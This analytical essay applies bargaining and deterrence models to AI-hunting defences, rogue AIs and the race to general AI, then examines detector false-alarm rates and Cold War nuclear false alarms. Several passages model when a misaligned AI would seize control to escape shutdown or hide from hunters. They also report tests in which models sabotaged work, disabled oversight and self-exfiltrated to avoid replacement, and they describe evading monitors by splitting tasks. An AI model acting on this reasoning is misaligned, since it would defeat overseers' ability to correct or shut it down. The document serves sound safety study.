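If fighting would destroy 20% of the prize, B attacks only if it expects A's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. The threshold falls to about 11 points if fighting would destroy 10%, and to about 2 points if it would destroy 2%. If it would destroy half the prize, B would never have this reason to attack. A hunter that could delete a rival's systems without damaging data or power supplies would do less harm in each strike, but its owner would have a reason to strike over much smaller changes in relative strength.

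Powell showed that an advantage to striking first, the motive for preemption, works in the same way as a rival's growing power, the motive for prevention. Suppose A's chance of winning is higher by *f* when it attacks and lower by *f* when B attacks. If 2*f*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, no division of the prize will keep both sides from attacking. A side that negotiates lets its rival attack first, which shifts power towards the rival just as new data centres would.

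Peace can also be expensive to maintain. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war at the most favourable moment, even though he thought deterrence would work. The owner of an AI-hunting defence could reason similarly about a dangerous AI that it can contain only by monitoring it continuously for years.

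### A game between humans and misaligned AI

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply this kind of reasoning to misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals humans do not want. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other side or ignore it.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
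| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. The exact figures do not matter as long as their order stays the same.

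In Salib and Goldstein's model, a human attack can be a shutdown, retraining or total control of the AI, and an AI attack is anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. They assume that each side would try to disempower the other permanently, because a weaker attack would let the victim regroup and retaliate. They also assume that a successful attacker gains resources the victim would have used, that attacks consume resources, that mutual attacks consume more than one-sided ones, and that attacking is better than having to defend.

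The game covers AIs of moderate power, which have some chance of escaping human control but would run serious risks in an all-out conflict. Humans can switch off a weaker system, and a system that could reliably overpower humanity might have nothing to fear from humans. Salib and Goldstein put the AI systems of their time in the weaker group.

They expect humans to attack largely for commercial reasons. A company whose AI shares 40% of the company's goals would rather replace it with one that shares 80%. If the AI resisted, the law and probably the government would support the company. The company would get most of the benefit from shutting down the AI, but the AI could retaliate against anyone likely to help the company.

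Reassurance could solve this problem in the models of reciprocal fear, but here convincing an AI that humans are peaceful would increase its incentive to attack. The AI gains 1,000 by attacking if it expects humans to attack too, and 2,000 if it is certain they will leave it alone.

Fearon describes a similar situation between two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Repeated dealings often help people cooperate because a cheat can expect to be punished later, but here the victim is killed and cannot retaliate. Fearon doubts that wars often start in quite this way. In 1914, European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that summer.

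### What happens if the victim can hit back

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the relationship better, and changing one payoff is enough to change the equilibria. If the victim can hit back, so that a lone attacker gets 2,500 instead of 5,000, attacking a peaceful opponent yields 500 less than leaving it alone. Mutual restraint therefore becomes an equilibrium. Mutual attack remains one, because a side that waits while the other attacks still gets nothing.

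A side loses 500 if it attacks a peaceful opponent and saves 1,000 if it attacks an opponent that was about to strike, so the strike threshold derived above is 500/(500 + 1,000), or 1/3. If retaliation reduced a lone attacker's payoff only to 2,900, the threshold would be about 9%, and a modest scare could end the peace. If the lone attacker's payoff were 2,500 but the victim could also save 500 of its own resources, the threshold would be 1/2.

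Restraint requires that both sides be able to retaliate, so that each has something to lose by attacking. If humans can retaliate but the AIs cannot, an AI attack on peaceful humans yields 2,500, while a human attack on peaceful AIs still yields 5,000. Humans then do better by attacking, whatever the AIs do. The AIs can predict this, so they attack too. Backups and manual controls would reduce the harm to humans, but in this game they would not make the AIs wait. Few defenders would want to give a misaligned AI the means to retaliate.

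### Hiding, bargaining or acting early

A rogue AI that knows a defence is hunting it can do roughly three things: hide and build up its resources, try to reach a bargain, or act against the defence while it still can. Fearon's and Powell's models suggest that a growing side should keep the peace for as long as possible, because its position improves with time. However, Monteiro and Debs point out in *An Economic Theory of War* (2018) that these models do not explain why Germany and Japan, which they class as weak and rising, went to war in the Second World War. Goldstein notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that a rising power may strike first if it expects the declining power to attack before the balance shifts.

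A model by Denis Saklakov shows how expected deletion can change an AI's choice. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI that earns a reward *r* in every period it keeps running. It values a reward one period away at γ times the same reward today. Humans shut it down with probability *p* in each period. Alternatively, it can pay a one-off cost *C* to seize control and remove the risk of shutdown for good. The two options are worth:

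- cooperating: *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*))
- confronting: −*C* + γ*r*/(1 − γ)

With a reward of *r* = 1 per period, a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, cooperation is worth about 50 to the AI. Confrontation is worth 99 minus the losses from fighting, so the AI does better by fighting if those losses are less than about 49 periods of reward. With no risk of shutdown, cooperation is worth 100 and confrontation at most 99, so the AI has no reason to fight. A very short-sighted AI has no reason to fight either, because it cares little about the future that confrontation would secure.

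Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds, but a real rogue AI would risk failure. To include that risk in the model, suppose that a failed attempt leads to immediate deletion and that confrontation has no other cost. The AI should then confront if its chance of success, multiplied by 99, is greater than the value of cooperating.

| Risk of deletion per period | Value of cooperating | Chance of success that makes confrontation worthwhile |
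|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | None is high enough |
| 1% | 50 | Above 51% |
| 10% | 9 | Above 9% |
| 50% | 2 | Above 2% |

A hunting defence changes both sides of this comparison. Suppose a rogue AI faces a 1% risk of deletion per period and has a 40% chance of defeating its pursuers, and so does better to keep quiet. A new hunter then raises the risk of deletion to 10% and cuts the AI's chance of success to 20%. The AI now acts at once, because 20% is well above the 9% it now needs. To make it wait again, the hunter would have to push the AI's chance of success below 9%. A moderately good hunter could therefore be more provocative than a very poor or an excellent one.

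Hiding is more attractive if the AI's chance of success is growing. Ignoring what the AI gains while it waits, a 1% risk of deletion makes waiting one more period worthwhile if the chance of success grows by more than about 2% of its current value. With a 10% risk, it has to grow by about 12%, and with a 50% risk it has to double. A rogue AI that is capturing new machines quickly might therefore hide even from a fairly effective hunter, but it has reason to act once its growth slows.

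Gruetzemacher's suggestion that an AI facing replacement might take large risks also fits this model. Unpredictable deletion encourages an AI to act immediately, but an AI that knows exactly when it will be replaced does best to keep earning rewards until just before that date. By then it has only one period of rewards left to lose, so even a 2% chance of success is worth taking.

The incentive also depends on which AIs the defence deletes. If it deletes only AIs that have left their authorised machines, an AI that stays keeps the full value of cooperating. Staying offers no protection if the defence also deletes AIs that have not left. Salib and Goldstein similarly argue that the threat of legal penalties does little to deter an AI that already expects humans to shut it down, because breaking the rules cannot leave it much worse off.

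Bargaining would require each side to believe promises that the other would later have reason to break. Goldstein notes that some of the obvious terms would also shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI, and being allowed to improve itself would let it grow stronger. A rogue AI that reveals where its copies are running, in return for its pursuers' promise not to delete them, immediately loses its main protection.

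Salib and Goldstein find similar difficulties with a legal right not to be deleted. In their game, such a right could make obedience worthwhile for AIs if it gave them more than the 1,000 they get from fighting while leaving humans with more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met when a successful lone attack is worth 5,000, but not when it is worth 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right while they were still stronger, and AIs would know this. Salib and Goldstein instead favour rights to make contracts and hold property, which could make continued peace more valuable to both sides.

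Better verification might eventually make bargains more credible. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, as one way AIs might prove their commitments. These tools could help a defender check an AI's promise, but the AI would still need some assurance about the defender.

### Whether AI systems would act like players in a game

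These models assume that an AI has lasting goals and chooses whatever serves them best. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which versions of Claude and GPT-4, told that systems with different goals would replace them, inserted subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable oversight and tried to copy themselves to other servers. The tests show that an AI can act to avoid replacement in a particular setting, but not that it would pursue that aim for months. An AI whose goals change with its instructions has no stable set of future outcomes to protect, so a formula that adds up its future rewards may predict very little about its behavior.

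Unstable or badly learned goals would not necessarily make an AI safer. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect apples and avoid monsters. The AI could pick up shields for protection, and it kept collecting them in a world without monsters. An AI trained among defensive systems that hunt dangerous AIs might similarly learn to evade or disable those systems even when they posed no threat. Neither reassurance nor deterrence would necessarily change such a habit.

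An AI may also not act as a single player. Salib and Goldstein argue that millions of copies with identical goals could behave like one decision-maker if they coordinated. Goldstein's paper also allows for looser groups, such as different AIs acting together under an agreement. Without coordination, one nervous copy could start a fight that the others would have avoided. But coordination might make deletion less threatening, because an AI that cares only about completing a task loses little if a hunter deletes one copy and another continues the task.

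Some AIs may accept shutdown. Saklakov models an aligned AI as one that would always lose more than it gained by confronting humans, and in that case peace can last. If the AI would lose nothing by confronting humans, Saklakov finds no stable peace, because humans who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first. This result assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but Saklakov also cites evidence that working them out can be computationally intractable. A defender might therefore delete an AI that would have cooperated. If that AI truly accepts shutdown, the defender loses the AI's work but does not start a fight.

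### Governments racing to general AI

Governments fit the assumption of lasting goals better than AI systems do, and several recent models of the race for artificial general intelligence use similar reasoning. Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) presents a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other. MAIM would use the threat of sabotage to restrain both governments, but in this game both carry it out.

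Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AI breakthrough might make possible. Each makes the competition more intense and less stable. The effect of repeated play is the most surprising, since repetition often makes cooperation easier. Fearon's gunslingers suggest one possible reason. A government cannot count on punishing a betrayal later if the betrayal might leave it permanently behind.

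Governments might race even when they expect racing to harm them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which leading the race has a negative expected value but falling behind is worse. If leading were worth −10 and following −30, each government would try to lead, although both would be better off if neither raced. The paper concludes that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they leave these payoffs unchanged. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument and finds a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, mainly because neither side could commit to a settlement.

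Root's last model adds risks that accumulate for both countries, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI. In that model, these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also allows for the possibility that winning the race does the winner more harm than good. It cites work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each government would prefer to hold back if it could be confident that the other would too. If they are right, reassurance becomes useful again, because evidence that one government has paused gives the other a reason to pause.

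## How detection errors turn into mistaken strikes

The models above assume each side already has an estimate of the probability of attack. The owner of an AI-hunting defence would base much of that estimate on a detector, and detectors make mistakes. An alarm justifies a strike only if the chance that it is correct exceeds the strike threshold. When real threats are rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is very accurate.

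### How often an alarm is right

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags as dangerous. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases it fails to flag. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are dangerous.

Suppose a cloud company's detector examines 1 million agent sessions a day, and one session in 10 million is dangerous. The detector misses 1% of dangerous sessions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. A dangerous session turns up about once every ten days, and the detector almost always catches it. It also flags about 1,000 harmless sessions a day, or 10,000 in the same ten days. So only about 0.01% of its alarms are correct, although it classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly.

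Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. In words, the chance that an alarm is right equals the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, that chance is

*b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The rule is easier to use with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − *m*)/*f*, which here is 0.99/0.001, or 990. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at about 1 to 10 million, so they rise only to about 1 to 10,000.

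Suppose a dangerous session amounts to an attack and the company has the strike threshold of 1/7 from the earlier example. It then needs at least one true alarm for every six false ones. It gets one true alarm every ten days, so it can have at most six false alarms among the 10 million sessions it examines in that time. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 6 in 10 million. Eliminating misses would make almost no difference, because the 10,000 false alarms would remain.

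Computer security has long faced this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that produces 1 million log records a day, of which 20 come from intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop paying attention.

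Later measurements support Axelsson's argument. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million alerts recorded at an American supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's staff faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were related to a successful attack. This figure matches the example partly by chance, since one intrusion can set off more than a thousand alerts. About half of all alerts correctly matched activity that had a legitimate explanation, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. Network alerts also could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in that period.

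A detector with these error rates can still be useful if an alarm only sends a session to a human reviewer or pauses it for a few minutes. But if each alarm deleted a program on someone else's server, the cloud company would carry out about 1,000 wrongful strikes a day.

### Error rates measured in 2025 and 2026

Tests of detectors for AI agents usually contain far more bad behaviour than real networks do, which makes flags look more reliable than they would be in use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) evaluated a detector of failed agent runs on airline and retail tasks. Failures made up 87% of the test runs, and at least 97% of the flags were correct. The detector caught 63% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of successful runs. At the same error rates, only 25% of flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% failed.

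In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) likewise point out that misuse is rare in the world but common in benchmarks. They report how much misuse each detector catches at false alarm rates of up to 10%. For the cloud company, a 10% rate would mean 100,000 false alarms a day.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector on agents that someone was trying to recruit into leaking information. It caught 31 of 38 leaking actions and flagged 5.5% of the actions in episodes where the agent refused. Of the actions it flagged, 24% were real leaks.

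The most useful figures come from *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a working system at the ride-hailing company Uber. The system examines more than 10,000 agent sessions a day. Of the alerts that reached human reviewers, 34% were real problems, 49% were false, and 17% were correct but harmless, mostly because Uber's own security staff were testing its defences. A defence that attacked whatever it detected would have attacked those staff too. The most common real problem was exposed credentials, such as passwords. Such leaks are presumably much more common than rogue AIs, so a detector looking only for rogue AIs would probably have a far larger share of false alarms.

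In a separate benchmark, Uber's system caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 1% would still have about a 7% chance of raising none in 260 tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 6 in 10 million, a tester would need about 5 million harmless cases with no false alarms. A test of this size therefore cannot establish that an alarm about a very rare danger passes a strike threshold of 1/7.

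### The same alarm in a crisis

Suppose the cloud company receives an intelligence report that a rival has released agents onto its network, and now believes that 1% of sessions are dangerous. An alarm still multiplies the odds that a session is dangerous by 990, but those odds now start at 1 to 99, so they rise to 10 to 1. The company concludes that an alarm is right about 91% of the time, far above a strike threshold of 1/7.

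If the report is wrong, the detector still flags about 1,000 harmless sessions a day, as it did the week before, but the company now believes about 910 of them are attacks. The company applied Bayes' rule correctly but started from a false belief.

A suspicion of much less than 1% is enough to justify a strike. The table uses three strike thresholds from the earlier examples. The middle column gives the false alarm rate the company would need in normal times, and the last column gives the prior suspicion at which an alarm from its existing detector justifies a strike.

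| Strike threshold | False alarm rate needed in normal times | Prior suspicion at which the existing detector is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (50%) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1/7 (14%) | 6 in 10 million | 1 in 6,000 |
| 1/31 (3%) | 30 in 10 million | 1 in 30,000 |

The company could test its suspicion by counting alarms. If 1% of sessions really were dangerous, the detector would raise about 10,900 alarms a day instead of 1,000, so an ordinary number of alarms would be good evidence that the report was wrong. An hour of data would be enough, if someone thought to check and the company could safely wait that long. The check does not work when the report concerns one particular program, because there is no alarm count to compare.

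Crises can also lead people to demand less evidence. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how American or Russian leaders might mistake a false alarm for an attack. According to its *Appendix and Supplement*, a signal from only one type of sensor would be enough for a high-confidence warning when tension was high. The loss of a sensor to presumed hostile action would also count as a sign of attack. Analysts at RAND note that leaders may also be more willing to launch in response to an apparent attack during a crisis. When leaders already expect the worst, one false signal could therefore have an effect that would normally take two.

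### How small risks accumulate

Most false alarms lead to nothing because somebody checks them. Suppose the company takes 200 alarms a year seriously enough to consider a strike, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a wrongful one. The chance of at least one wrongful strike in a year is then 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Over ten years it is about 86%. To keep the yearly risk at 1%, the company would have to reduce the chance per alarm to 1 in 20,000.

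Wallace, Crissey and Sennott applied similar reasoning to data on false alarms from NORAD, the North American air defence command, in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986). They concluded that if the superpowers adopted launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. The estimate depends heavily on assuming launch on warning, but it shows how a risk that looks small for each alarm can become large over a few weeks of frequent alarms.

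These calculations treat alarms as independent, but real alarms often come in groups. In *Pre-Crime for Agents*, independent flags at the intended rate of 5% would have produced at least one false alarm in about 69% of episodes. The actual figure was 59%, because several flags tended to fall in the same episode. Grouping makes a year without false alarms more likely, but it also means that false alarms may arrive together, and people can easily mistake them for independent confirmation of each other. Political scientist Paul Bracken, in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, describes a night in the 1956 Suez crisis when four unrelated reports looked like parts of a single Soviet move.

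### Fewer false alarms or fewer misses

Most detectors give each case a suspicion score, and the owner chooses the score at which an alarm sounds. A higher cut-off produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Suppose the cloud company could cut its false alarms tenfold by accepting a miss rate of 50%. An alarm would then be right about 0.05% of the time, five times as often as before. But the company would miss a dangerous session every 20 days, instead of one about every three years.

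Uber's engineers found the same trade-off on a small scale. Their system has a quick first stage that clears sessions that look harmless. When they removed it and examined every session closely, the system caught about 80% of attacks instead of 67%, but it also raised two false alarms. They kept the first stage for everyday use because false alarms take up so much staff time.

The best cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and how much time a response needs. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an intelligence analyst deciding when to warn a leader, with the attack on Pearl Harbor as its example. An analyst who waits for better evidence may leave the leader too little time to act. American doctrine for warning forces in a region of conflict allows some false warnings in order to gain time, according to the Nautilus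 Institute, a security research organisation. An owner hunting an agent that doubles every hour would feel the same pressure to set a low cut-off, which produces the most mistaken strikes.

Waiting can help if the danger grows slowly. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal, which is too expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. In the cloud company's case, a second alarm about the same session would multiply the odds by another 990 if it came from new evidence, but would add little if the detector had repeated the same mistake.

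### When a second detector helps

Suppose the cloud company buys a second detector with the same error rates and acts only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, both will flag about one in a million harmless sessions, or about one a day. They will still catch 98% of dangerous sessions. A joint alarm is right about 9% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a single detector. Requiring a third independent detector to agree would raise this to about 99%.

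If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the company still gets 500 false alarms a day, and about 0.02% of alarms are correct. That is twice the rate with the first detector alone, whereas an independent second detector would raise the rate almost a thousandfold, to about 9%. Even if the second detector repeated only 1% of the first one's false alarms, only about 1% of alarms would be correct.

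Organisations can also require several members to agree before they strike. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, analyses a coalition of states that votes on whether to retaliate. If each of *n* members votes to retaliate with probability *q* when there has been no attack, and the coalition needs at least *τ* votes, the chance of a mistaken retaliation is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *q*ᵏ(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = *τ* to *n*

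where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*. The chance of retaliating after a real attack has the same form, with *p*, the probability that a member votes to retaliate when the attack is real, in place of *q*. The table shows the results for four members with *p* = 80% and *q* = 5%.

| Votes needed | Retaliates after a real attack | Retaliates by mistake |
|---|---|---|
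| 1 of 4 | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 97.3% | 1.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 81.9% | 0.05% |
| 4 of 4 | 41.0% | 0.0006% |

In Aambø's simulations of four-member coalitions, majority rule usually gave the best balance, and letting one member decide was the worst arrangement. Aambø assumes members judge independently but calls this highly unlikely in practice, since allies share intelligence and influence one another.

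Detectors built from language models may make many of the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. Using the two best detectors may therefore provide a less independent check than using one good detector and one unusual one.

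Forecasting experiments give an idea of how much independence is lost. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimated that ten agents running the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using different models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, out of a maximum of 1. At that level, three models would be worth about 1.2 independent ones. Forecasting differs from hunting rogue AIs, so these figures do not measure how much the errors of two real detectors overlap, but an owner who assumes the errors are independent is probably wrong.

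Before a crisis, owners could measure how often their detection models make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives models pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true. A model that accepts both claims has made a mistake, and two models that accept both have made the same mistake. Using different kinds of sensors should also help. A meter that records a data centre's electricity use and a language model that reads the centre's logs are likely to fail for different reasons.

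### One side's mistake is the other side's true alarm

When one company's hunter mistakes another's for a rogue AI and strikes it, as in the earlier example, only the first alarm is false. The strike is a real attack, so the alarms that follow on both sides are correct. More accurate detectors would therefore not stop the fighting once it had begun.

Each side is therefore exposed to the other's errors as well as its own. If each company has an 18% yearly chance of wrongly striking the other, the chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 33%. A company that made its own detector perfect would still face an 18% chance of a wrongful strike by its rival, so it has some reason to help the rival reduce its false alarms, as with the padlock in Schelling's example.

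Warning systems can become coupled, each reacting to the other, before anyone strikes. Bracken argues that American and Soviet warning systems monitored each other so closely that they had in some respects become one system. In 1978, two Soviet submarines came unusually close to the American coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually moved aircraft to other bases, and the submarines soon withdrew. In a crisis, however, Bracken warns that each side could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack and respond with more precautions of its own.

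AI-hunting defences could do this much faster. When the cloud company becomes nervous, it may order its hunters to search more widely, and some may enter networks that the rival also uses. The rival's detector flags the intrusion, and the rival sends out its own hunters. Both companies then get more alarms and are already more suspicious when each one arrives, so an alarm that neither would have acted on in the morning may pass both strike thresholds by the afternoon.

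### Hiding and faking evidence

The calculations so far assume that error rates stay the same whoever is being watched, but an adversary will try to change them. A rogue AI can raise the miss rate by behaving like ordinary software or by dividing its work into harmless-looking steps. Pramod and colleagues tested detectors against users who split a harmful task in this way, and against outsiders who planted instructions in material that an agent reads. Detectors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful sessions from harmless ones well in both cases, while those that judged the content of the conversation did little better than chance on the planted instructions. Even the better detectors often failed to raise the alarm at the right point in a split-up task, and an alarm after the last step comes too late to prevent the harm.

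Attempts to reduce false alarms can make intruders harder to detect. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that when security teams narrow a detection rule so that it no longer flags legitimate activity, the rule tends to stay narrow. An intruder who learns which activities the rule now ignores can imitate them.

An adversary may also want to cause an alarm. Suppose that during the crisis above, when the cloud company believes 1% of sessions are dangerous, a third party plants convincing evidence of an attack in another 1%. The false alarm rate is now about 1.1%, and about 48% of alarms are correct. The company still believes 91% are, because it measured its detector on sessions nobody had tampered with. If the company treats a lost sensor as a sign of attack, an adversary can also cause an alarm by disabling one.

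States already fake evidence about who is responsible for attacks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) cites American officials' finding that Russian military intelligence attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Misidentification can also happen without deception. In 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US military networks. The Defense Department at first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from.

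Baliga and colleagues model a defender who faces several possible attackers and sees only imperfect evidence of who attacked. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack more safely. In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence because the defender becomes more willing to act on a warning, but detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the defender cannot tell who carried them out.

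In one of their examples, Iran will retaliate only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks, but any attack that looks Saudi really is Saudi. Iran then improves its detector and catches every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. It can no longer be sure enough about attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating against them, and Saudi Arabia attacks more often. That makes Iran less sure about attacks that look Israeli as well. In the end Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

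A better detector could weaken deterrence in the same way among owners of AI-hunting defences if it found more intrusions without identifying their source. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says AI could improve attribution by analysing large amounts of evidence, but could also make it harder if attackers use similar tools or imitate one another's style. If two rival companies build their hunters on the same commercial model, the hunters may leave nearly identical traces, and so may a criminal's agent that runs on that model.

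## What nuclear false alarms show about acting on warning

During much of the Cold War, American and Soviet officers had to judge whether alarms signaled real attacks, often within minutes. Several alarms were false, and none led to a launch. The danger of each alarm depended partly on the sensors and partly on how the country had planned to respond to a warning of attack.

### Launching on warning or riding out the attack

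Launching on warning, before a reported attack lands, protects weapons at fixed sites. Silos, runways and command posts stay in one place, so an enemy may hope to destroy them all at once. If the missiles will be gone before the enemy's warheads arrive, the enemy gains little by trying. But leaders have to decide on sensor data alone, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. Leaders then know that the attack is real, but their country has to absorb it first, and enough weapons and communications must survive for them to respond. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that the Soviet Union chose this posture after considering launch on warning and rejecting it, because American missiles were not yet accurate enough for a disarming strike and Soviet radars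 would have detected an attack too late. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country with such a force does not have to launch on warning to be able to retaliate.

Soviet procedures reflected this choice. In peacetime, the launch system was physically unable to carry out a launch order. After a warning, the leadership could issue a "preliminary command", which readied the system without launching any missiles. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

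Launch under attack is a compromise between launching on warning and waiting until the attack is over. Barrett and colleagues use the term for a launch that requires reports from both satellites and radar, while launch on warning requires only one of them. In the Soviet version, which Moscow began to prepare in the early 1980s, missiles would launch after the first explosions but before the attack ended. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, concluded that accidental war was not very probable if the United States launched under attack, but significantly more likely if it launched on warning.

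### How much time is left to decide

Decision time is what remains of a missile's flight after everything else that has to happen first:

decision time = flight time − detection − confirmation − briefing − transmission of orders

Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, put the flight time of a land-based missile at about 30 minutes. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, satellites that detect the heat of a launch gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, and the northern radars gave about 15. Confirming a satellite report by radar therefore took 10 to 15 minutes. The collection also quotes Robert Gates, a former White House official and later defence secretary, who put the president's decision time at three to seven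 minutes. If 15 minutes remained after radar confirmation, that would leave 8 to 12 minutes for the briefing and the orders. This estimate is approximate because the figures come from different years.

Missiles from submarines can leave no time to decide. A coastal radar system of the 1960s gave three to seven minutes of warning, less than the 8 to 12 minutes allowed for briefing and orders in the calculation above. Barrett and colleagues estimate that decision time ranges from half an hour, in an optimistic case for land-based missiles, to effectively zero for submarine missiles. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how William Odom, a White House military assistant, took the call and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five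 minutes".

Short missile flight times also push governments to act on less evidence. Wallace and colleagues found that leaders in a crisis would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning. A country that doesn't wait for a second sensor to confirm the warning gives its leaders more minutes to decide, but with less evidence.

### Four false alarms

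At about three in the morning on 9 November 1979, according to Robert Gates, a caller told Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski intended to call the president, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. A National Security Archive posting puts the number on the warning screens at 1,400. Ten fighters took off during the alarm, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

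The false alarm began when a simulated Soviet attack, which NORAD was running to test its computers, somehow reached the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual explanation that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. It is better established that the alarm ended because radars and satellites showed no attack, and because relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to be sceptical from the start.

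The second alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's command centre received signs of a separate submarine attack.

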